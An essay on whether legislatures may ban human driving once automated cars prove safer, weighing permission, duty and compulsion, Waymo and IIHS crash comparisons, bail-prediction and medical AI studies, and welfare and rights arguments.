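# Justifying the removal of human decision-making when machines do better: welfare, rights and the structure of law

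## What has to be justified, and to whom

An automated vehicle is a car that can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver for all or part of a journey. If such cars cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers do, a legislature could go beyond allowing them and ban people from driving on public roads. An article in The Conversation argues that governments should do this once robot drivers are safe enough to use in large numbers, with places set aside for people who drive as a hobby. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, predicted such a ban in 2015 because "you can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine", as Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015) reported. Philosophers have since defended versions of the proposal. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, would keep human drivers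 out of regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer, and they look for a compromise with people who love driving.

When a machine makes fewer mistakes than people at some task, such as driving, someone may propose taking the task away from people. Removal here means ending a person's power to make a decision, rather than advising or assisting them. A legislature could in principle take this power from judges who decide on bail, bank employees who grant credit, or doctors who make diagnoses.

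### Permission, duty and compulsion

Anyone who says "Once automated cars are safer, people may no longer drive" has answered three separate questions: whether the law should permit the machine, whether a person who is free to choose ought to choose it, and whether the state may compel people to use it when they would rather not.

Permission is the easiest of these to justify, because everyone keeps their existing options and nobody has to get into the car. It still has to be justified, because the car shares the road with people who never agreed to its presence. Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, points out in *Machine Performance and Human Failure* (2018), on the Oxford Law Blogs, that we cannot avoid having other humans around us, whereas machines are there only because somebody decided to admit them. That decision remains contested. In July 2026 John Stossel was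 still arguing with politicians who oppose the cars, in Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026). The road-safety group Families for Safe Streets accepts that the cars could save many lives, but asks in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) how safe is safe enough, and who decides.

A duty to use the machine is harder to justify than permission to use it. The North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that a permissible act may be one of several acceptable acts, whereas failing to do one's duty is wrong. An argument for a duty therefore has to show that the alternatives are unacceptable, and showing that the machine is good is not enough. The essay sets four conditions for a duty. The machine must significantly lower risks that other people bear involuntarily, and the possible harm must be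 severe. There must be no alternative that is considerably more efficient or spreads the risks considerably more fairly. Finally, the machine must not burden its user excessively.

Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, set four conditions for a duty to use an automated car: it must be as easy to obtain as an ordinary one, comparable in cost, comparably effective at getting people where they want to go, and less dangerous to others. Only the last condition is about safety, and whether the cost condition is met depends on the person. Someone renting a car for a road trip has a duty to take the automated one if the price is the same. Someone who already owns an ordinary car, and would have to buy a new one, may have no such duty for years.

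Compulsion needs still more justification, partly because a ban applies to both of those drivers despite the difference between them. Bhargava and Berkey therefore argue for compulsion separately. They reject an immediate ban on driving, because most people could not afford to replace their cars at once, and defend a ban on making and selling new ordinary cars for public roads. Anyone who wants the state to enforce a duty must also explain why it should not be left to conscience. Most people think they have a duty to keep a promise to a friend, but hardly anyone thinks the police should enforce it. The state may have additional reasons that no single driver has, though these need their own argument. For example, if automated cars avoid collisions partly by coordinating with one another, some of the benefit arrives only when nearly everyone uses them.

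It is easy to treat the case for allowing a machine to do a task as a case for banning people from doing it. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles until they are safer than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for people to drive once the vehicles are safer for third parties. Taken literally, this leaves no level of safety at which both kinds of driver may properly share the road. They do give reasons for moving from wrong to illegal, and they concede that governments will have to live with mixed traffic for a long time, but their summary of the argument rests both the permission and the ban on relative safety alone.

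### How far a decision can move

A machine can take part in a decision to different degrees. With advice, the machine supplies information and the person decides, as when a car beeps because it is drifting out of its lane or a judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail. With assistance and override, the machine does some of the work, but the person remains in charge and can overrule it. With a default, the machine decides unless the person steps in. Only a mandate, which is a legal duty to use the machine, fully removes the person from the decision. For driving, a mandate amounts to a ban on human driving wherever the duty applies.

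A default can come close to a mandate, however. Sparrow and Howard doubt that an ordinary person "supervising" a car that is 99.9% reliable will keep watching the road, and they cite estimates that a distracted supervisor needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than thirty, to grasp the situation again. A distracted supervisor's override is therefore nearly useless in an emergency. Markets could also take away much of people's power to drive before any legislature votes on it. Sparrow and Howard expect hire companies to prefer cars without steering wheels, and insurers to charge less to people who give up the option of driving.

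The engineering body SAE International grades the machine's share of driving on a scale from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021):

- **Level 0:** the person drives. Warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking do not count as automation.
- **Level 1:** the person drives, and the car helps with either steering or speed.
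- **Level 2:** the person still drives and must watch the road, while the car helps with both.
- **Level 3:** the car drives, but the person must take over when prompted, to keep the journey safe.
- **Level 4:** the car drives and needs no rescue, but only within limits.
- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself to any destination.

A level 4 car is limited to its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and speeds its engineers built it for. The level describes whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can operate at level 2 on one street and level 4 on the next.

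These levels measure how much the machine does, not how much the person is still allowed to do. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, shows the difference by classifying trips as well as features. On one kind of trip you never need to drive but may if you want, while on another you never need to drive and are not allowed to. The car's driving ability can be identical on both, so an engineer can establish that nobody needs to drive without settling whether anybody may.

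The level of automation also affects how wide a mandate could sensibly be. Bhargava and Berkey assume level 5 cars throughout, while Sparrow and Howard assume only level 4 cars that can handle cities and sealed country roads. Banning human driving outside the cars' operational design domain would stop people from travelling by car there at all, which would be much harder to defend.

### The people who are owed a reason

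Four kinds of people can ask why a decision should move to a machine: the person who would no longer make it, the user who relies on the machine, third parties who bear some of the risk but neither make the decision nor use the machine, and the person the decision is about. Who these people are depends on the task.

| Task | Loses the decision | User | Third party | Person the decision is about |
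|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Passenger | Pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars | Usually nobody |
| Bail | Judge | Court | People a released defendant might harm | Defendant |
| Credit | Bank employee | Bank | Savers who would share the bank's losses | Applicant |
| Diagnosis | Doctor | Hospital | People an infectious patient might meet | Patient |

A driver whose decisions are handed to a machine may care less about the safety figures than about who gets to act on them. In *The Day You're Not Allowed to Drive*, the AI Philosopher responds to the futurist Peter Diamandis, who also predicts a ban on human driving, by complaining that a small group of influential people is announcing what everyone else will be forbidden to do. A lower crash rate does not answer that complaint, even if it is overheated. People who drive for a living would also lose their income.

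The user is often the same person who would otherwise be driving, but as a user she is owed something different, an assurance about her own safety. A car that is safer than the average driver could still be more dangerous than a very careful driver. Bhargava and Berkey accept that their argument for a duty works only if the automated car is safer for its occupants as well as for everyone else. Other users, such as children and many people with disabilities, cannot drive, so automated cars would let them make more journeys without taking any decisions away from them.

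Third parties can object whichever way the law goes. A pedestrian did not choose to share her street with either machines or human drivers. She can ask why the machines are there and, if they really are safer, she can ask with equal force why human drivers are still there.

The last column of the table shows why driving is an imperfect model for the other cases. A car that brakes for a cyclist is not judging him. A defendant who stays in jail because of a machine's prediction might object that it replaced a person's judgment of him, even if the machine errs less often than the judge. His case raises the question of whether he has a right to a human decision, which road safety hardly does.

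### From a better record to a reason

Crash data, however extensive, can show that the machine imposes less risk than the driver, but we also need a principle to conclude that the driver must stop. Bhargava and Berkey openly state theirs, which is that a person must not use a means to an end if it puts others at significantly higher risk of death and injury than another means that is equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly. They say that, given their four conditions, the argument for a duty depends entirely on that principle.

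Someone could therefore accept every figure about automated cars and still reject a ban on human driving. The law professor Michael Dorf, in a 2016 column for Verdict, notes that American law generally requires products to be "safe enough" rather than the safest for sale, and does not, for example, make everyone drive a Volvo. Dorf nonetheless favours an eventual ban, because much of the safety gain would go to people in other vehicles. His case depends on who bears the risk as well as on the safety ratio.

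Anyone who says the machine is better must also specify which drivers it is better than, on which roads, and at what. A car may be excellent at avoiding collisions but useless to someone who drives for pleasure. Even if all these questions are settled in the machine's favour, the principle that makes its record a reason to remove human drivers can come from at least three places.

In an aggregate welfare argument, a change is right if its total gains exceed its total losses, whoever gains or loses. Applied to the opening proposal, this argument supports banning human driving if the lives saved, injuries prevented and time saved are worth more than the money, access and enjoyment lost.

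A rights-based argument starts from what individuals may claim against one another or against the state, even when overriding those claims would increase total welfare. It supports banning human driving if such driving exposes others to a risk they are entitled to refuse, and if drivers have no claim strong enough to counter theirs. Both sides can argue in these terms, so appealing to rights does not by itself settle whether to ban human driving.

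A legal-structural argument starts from the basic commitments of a legal system, such as its distinction between persons and things. On this argument, the law should ban human driving only if it can do so without treating people as inferior machines. Eidenmüller calls the moral outlook on which a society's law rests its "deep normative structure". He observes that on a crude welfare calculation, a marginal safety advantage over human drivers would be reason enough to admit the car and bar the human. But on an outlook that separates persons from machines, a legislature can consistently demand much more safety from the car before admitting it, and still let people drive.

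## Showing that the machine does better than people

However large a safety margin a legislature requires before it stops people from driving, somebody has to measure the margin. That means first choosing the outcome to count, then choosing the human performance to compare it with, then matching the roads and conditions, and finally having someone other than the manufacturer check the count. Anyone who makes the first two choices after seeing the data can pick the outcome and benchmark that give the answer they want.

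### What to count, and against whom

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to provide much evidence quickly. Injuries are far more common. Counting every crash produces data fastest, but many crashes are trivial. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A car that braked very abruptly might avoid a few serious crashes but cause many scrapes, so it would look dangerous in a count of all crashes despite an excellent record on serious ones. Anyone who argues that banning human driving would save lives therefore needs evidence about deaths, or at least about serious injuries.

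The human benchmark can be the average driver, a sober driver or a careful one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is still the right benchmark for predicting how a ban on human driving would change the total number of injuries, because the ban would apply to those people too. A careful driver who wants to know whether she would be safer as a passenger needs a stricter benchmark. British law also uses a stricter one, the "careful and competent" driver. Stricter benchmarks are hard to calculate, however. Waymo, defending its use of the average, points out that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which is needed to work out their crash rate.

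The case for removing human drivers also depends on how the machine compares with a person driving a new car that has automatic braking and similar aids. If these aids delivered most of the safety benefit, removing the driver would be hard to justify.

Location can outweigh all of this. In Waymo's figures, human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a machine that equalled San Francisco's drivers would look much worse than Phoenix's. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, therefore used human data for the same kinds of vehicle, road and place as Waymo's driving. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Neither the human nor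 the Waymo data include much driving in snow.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those of average drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
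|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are derived from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a simple calculation on those counts, assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for rare, independent events) and that the human rate is exact. They therefore account for chance variation in the crash counts but not for any error from a badly chosen benchmark.

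A poorly chosen human benchmark seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and that of human drivers. Waymo raises the human rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while driving hardly any miles, an assumption that favors the remaining drivers, those drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be nearly two-thirds lower. A benchmark error would also have to explain the difference in airbag deployments, where Waymo makes no correction for unreported crashes.

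The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in that study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars, so driver aids already on the road do not seem to close much of the gap.

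Waymo also reports gains for people outside the car, with 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. These figures matter more than the overall rate to an argument about third parties, because a car could in principle lower the overall rate by protecting its own passengers.

### What outsiders find

Waymo's employees designed most of this method and did the counting. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, about bumps that no ordinary driver would report to the police. To make the records comparable, the researchers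 read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, and a Poisson interval on the 64 crashes puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

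Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results can both be right, because the other one covers all police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's also includes later years and uses a benchmark weighted by district. But a legislator who saw only one result would get a very different impression of the cars' safety from one who saw only the other.

The IIHS comparison has biases in both directions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Crashes per mile are usually lower on freeways, so including those miles would make people look better than they are on city streets. Differences in speed limits favor Waymo, because low-speed crashes injure fewer people whoever is driving. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes were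 on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a taxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the federal categories for human crashes. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole benefit is an illusion, but a ban on human driving would put people who now drive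 themselves in automated cars, so a forecast for them should use data from cars with people inside.

Outside researchers also still depend on what the companies write. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the operators' descriptions. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing. Descriptions also often omit injuries, airbag deployment or the presence of police, so anyone relying on them could count too few reportable crashes. Even if the IIHS researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's true rate would still be about 37% lower than the human rate.

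None of these comparisons can be repeated for Tesla's robotaxis. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without mileage, Tesla's crash reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Jang's method doesn't need mileage, but its comparison stops in 2024, before Tesla opened its service in Austin. So for now, the evidence that automated cars are safer is mostly about Waymo. That matters if a law would make people use other companies' automated cars as well.

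### Failures that a crash rate leaves out

Injury statistics can miss dangerous driving, because a car can drive dangerously for a long time without hitting anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Austin school district documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

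Two recalls in 2026 concerned other gaps in Waymo's software. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, or enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. While it worked on repairs, Waymo tightened its weather limits and restricted freeway driving. That was presumably prudent, and human drivers could make the journeys instead. They could not do so under a nationwide ban on human driving, so anyone proposing a ban has to count the journeys that software faults would prevent as well as the crashes that the software avoids.

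The count may also miss some of the harm a car contributes to. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and includes only crashes in which someone or something touched its car. Police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, so the rule is fair, but both counts miss the harm a badly placed car causes without being touched.

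The same article's journalists read the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars, which suggests that excessive caution, such as stopping when people do not expect it, explains at most a small part of these rear-end crashes.

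Whether a machine did better than a person can depend on the benchmark, as a crash in Santa Monica shows. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out between cars near a primary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports. This comparison assumes that the human would also have been going 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going slower, because it was school drop-off time and NHTSA recorded other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

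### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

Suppose fatal events happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is then *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below *r*, we want a deathless record to have had at most a 5% chance of happening by luck at that rate:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024, *n* is about 250 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, because the chance of at most one death is *e*^(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*).

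Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but that distance alone does not meet the test. The formula for a record without deaths applies only if nobody was killed, and Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. The company says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The national figure is also a poor comparison, because it counts people killed on every kind of road, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes on city streets.

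A vehicle can also be involved in a fatal crash without causing it. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of fatal crashes involving Waymos would include his death. Comparing that count with a human benchmark would be seriously misleading unless the benchmark also included vehicles whose drivers did nothing wrong.

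Small improvements take far longer to demonstrate. If a machine's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have roughly a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. By then, engineers would have replaced its software many times. Waymo already pools the miles driven by successive versions, so its record partly describes versions no longer in use.

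A legislature deciding in the next few years will therefore have to use serious injuries as a stand-in for deaths. Waymo's record of three serious crashes where 58 were expected is strong evidence, but someone still has to argue that whatever prevents serious injuries on city streets also prevents deaths. That argument is harder to make for fast rural roads, for which Waymo's record provides little data.

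### When outcomes are visible for only some people

Researchers can observe how both human and machine drivers behave, but bail decisions are harder to compare. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back to court, so nobody can check directly whether jailing him was a mistake. A bank faces the same problem with applicants it turns down.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers made that their main outcome and called it "crime" for short. They trained an algorithm to predict it from the defendant's age, current charge and record, without using race.

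A judge might have noticed something in the courtroom that is missing from the file, such as a supportive family or a threatening manner, so the researchers could not assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. Instead, they used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80, the algorithm can choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because we know how all 90 behaved, we can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. The researchers made this kind of comparison and found that the algorithm chose better than the stricter judges.

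This comparison does not cover defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed. The best-known figures in the published paper come from a wider simulation of a policy that no court had tried. The simulation re-ranks all defendants by risk and estimates the missing outcomes. In it, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

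A critic can object that judges are trying to do more than predict missed court dates. They may care especially about violence, about racial disparities, or about a defendant who would lose his job in jail, so a decision that looks like a mistake may serve one of these other aims. The researchers found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because the data do not record every legitimate reason for leniency. The study gives good grounds for thinking that judges predict badly, but whether their decisions are bad also depends on what bail decisions are for.

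### Whether keeping a person involved helps

Keeping a person to correct an automated car creates the handover problem, in which the person must take control exactly when the machine fails, after a long period with nothing to do. Sparrow and Howard give two seconds as the minimum for regaining awareness, and a car at 60 mph covers 176 feet in that time. Even thirty seconds, in which the car covers half a mile, may not be enough. Sparrow and Howard add that people will lose driving skill as they practise less. Cameras can check that the supervisor is watching the road, but someone who has to watch the road has little reason to want an automated car. The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 happened with a paid safety driver in the seat.

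Moving the person to a control room does not remove the problem, because a remote operator starts with even less sense of the situation. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary federal findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Here the machine had the right doubt and the person supplied the wrong answer. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

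Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments on many tasks, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

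In one of the experiments, for example, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, which involved identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. One plausible explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine.

These averages come from experiments with older systems, and most participants had not worked with them for long. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of real bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The average across all the judges would support removing them all, but the difference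 between them suggests finding out what the best judges do.

In medicine, careful design seems to matter a great deal. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Software sorted the mammograms of about half the women by risk, so that one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest. In this group, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between screenings, against 1.76 with the usual two readers. This was enough to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and it also gave radiologists far less to read. But the trial didn't test the software alone, so it supports using software to assist radiologists but doesn't show whether removing them would be better or worse.

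AI assistance can also erode the human skill it depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. If the effect is real, people kept as a backup to the machine may become less useful in that role over time.

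### Signs of a bad comparison

Evidence of human error does not show that a machine would do better, because the machine can make errors of its own. People often say that human error causes more than nine in ten crashes, and infer that automation would prevent nearly all of them. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from 2020, estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third. To avoid the rest, engineers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's later record suggests that a company can do much better than a third, but the inference was still bad because it was not based on any measurement of the machine.

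Mismatched units are easier to miss. The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo rightly objects when critics compare its rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes, because that makes a fleet as safe as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

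An outcome can also reflect something other than safety. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which only the other vehicle did. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even when a person could have driven it home, so the difference in tows did not mean that the automated cars had suffered five times the damage. Labels can mislead too. One seemingly natural way of selecting "driverless" crashes from the federal files produced 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company, because another company had filled in the form differently.

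A machine's safety record is especially suspect if a human supervisor takes over whenever driving gets difficult. A crash that the supervisor prevents never enters the machine's record, and a crash after the supervisor takes control may be counted as a human failure. The machine is then judged mostly on easier driving. Such a record may show that the machine and supervisor drive safely together, but it is no evidence that the machine would drive safely after the law had removed the supervisor.

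## Adding up the gains and losses in welfare

In his column for Verdict, Michael Dorf calls the argument for banning human driving "really quite simple" because a ban would save many lives and prevent many more serious injuries. He acknowledges that some people would lose the fun of driving, and that others would be anxious in a car that nobody is driving, even if they were safer there. Dorf takes the anxiety seriously, because we let people who are afraid of flying go by road, although flying is much safer. He still thinks that on a simple cost-benefit analysis, saving tens of thousands of lives a year clearly outweighs both the fun and the anxiety.

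Dorf imagines a time when automated cars dominate the roads and are at most a tenth as likely as human drivers to have a serious crash. Few objections about money or pleasure could outweigh an advantage that large. When the advantage is smaller, we have to add up the gains and losses.

### What goes into the sum

For one year, with everything converted to money, the aggregate welfare argument supports a ban on human driving if this total is above zero:

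*Net gain = deaths and injuries avoided + time freed + mobility gained − extra cost of the cars − enjoyment lost − work lost − new risks*

When cars drive themselves, former drivers can work, read or sleep on the way. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Autonomous Driving*, counts this freed time as a benefit, along with the extra journeys of people who cannot drive. She also thinks legislatures will very likely outlaw human driving eventually, which would take away a pleasure from people who enjoy it.

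The new risk that is hardest to account for is a failure of the whole fleet. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but a bad software update or a successful cyberattack could affect every car from one company at once. In principle, we can include this risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. If there were a 1% chance each year of a failure that killed 50,000 people, we would subtract 500 deaths a year. But we can learn very little about the probability from the crash record of a fleet that has never failed in this way. A ban on human driving would also make such a failure more harmful, because fewer people would have the cars or the skill to keep traffic moving while engineers fixed the fault.

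The answer also depends on whether we compare the ban with today's roads or with roads where automated cars are permitted but optional. Somebody who wants to read on the way to work will switch to an automated car as soon as one is available and affordable, without any ban. Comparing the ban with today's roads therefore credits it with time and mobility that permission alone would have produced. The ban changes only the journeys of people who would otherwise have kept driving, so we should weigh the harm it prevents on those journeys against whatever the drivers lose by stopping.

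### Why a marginal safety gain seems to be enough

Suppose that an automated car and a human-driven one cost the same, take the same time and are equally pleasant, but the automated car is 1% less dangerous. Letting one person switch lowers the expected harm and makes nothing else worse, so the law should allow the automated car. The same is true for every further person who switches, so total welfare is highest when nobody drives. The reasoning that justifies allowing automated cars therefore also justifies banning human driving.

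In a 2018 post for the Oxford Law Blogs, Eidenmüller calls this calculation overly simplified and misleading because it leaves out things that are hard to quantify, especially the joy of driving, which only humans experience.

To a welfarist, who judges laws only by how well people's lives go as a result, a risk can be worth taking when the only alternative is to stay at home, and stop being worth taking once there is a safer way to make the same journey. This answers the suspicion that the argument proves too much because it lets a slightly better machine make human driving unacceptable after a century of acceptance. Dorf's example is the turn signal. Few cars had one before the 1940s, but nobody would now defend selling a car without one, even though drivers can still use hand signals.

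The weak point is the assumption that the two cars are otherwise equal. When the advantage is 1%, almost any difference in cost or enjoyment could reverse the result.

### Deploying early or waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research institute, made the best-known attempt to show that a small advantage justifies allowing machines into use. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures they modelled. In one, consumers can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of the miles Americans travel by 2060. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive only in 2040 but spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070, the early cars have saved about 1.1 million lives and the late ones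 about 580,000.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying factors such as the growth of travel and the safety of ordinary cars. Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), their full study, is slightly more cautious, concluding that waiting leads at best to a comparable number of deaths. Even that would require the cars to improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible because the software learns largely from experience on the road.

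Developments since then make it less implausible. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that in December 2025 companies were still running level 4 vehicles mainly in their own commercial fleets. Waymo built up its large safety advantage over a distance equal to less than 0.01% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Simulation may explain part of this. Waymo (2026) describes software that looks for bad driving in millions of road miles each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, which include rare events the cars have not yet encountered on the road.

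This progress was slow, since the project began at Google in 2009, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Wider deployment might have sped it up. But at least one company reached a large safety advantage without first selling millions of cars that were barely better than human drivers, so the argument for tolerating such cars is weaker than it was in 2017. The argument against holding back cars that are already much safer is unaffected, because each year of delay still means more deaths.

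RAND's first scenario also assumes that road deaths would rise without automated cars, as people travel more. But American road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, to an estimated 36,640, while mileage rose by 0.9%, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. One year does not establish a trend, but if human driving keeps getting safer, automated cars will have fewer deaths to prevent. Kalra and Groves (2017) allow for this in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* by letting users set the future safety of ordinary cars, and they say that the model does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve.

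Kalra thinks the cars should go on sale when they are somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. Her husband was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the study. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, finds both the case for early deployment and an objection to it compelling. The objection is that we would not defend a trial of a new cancer drug by saying that people would die of cancer anyway.

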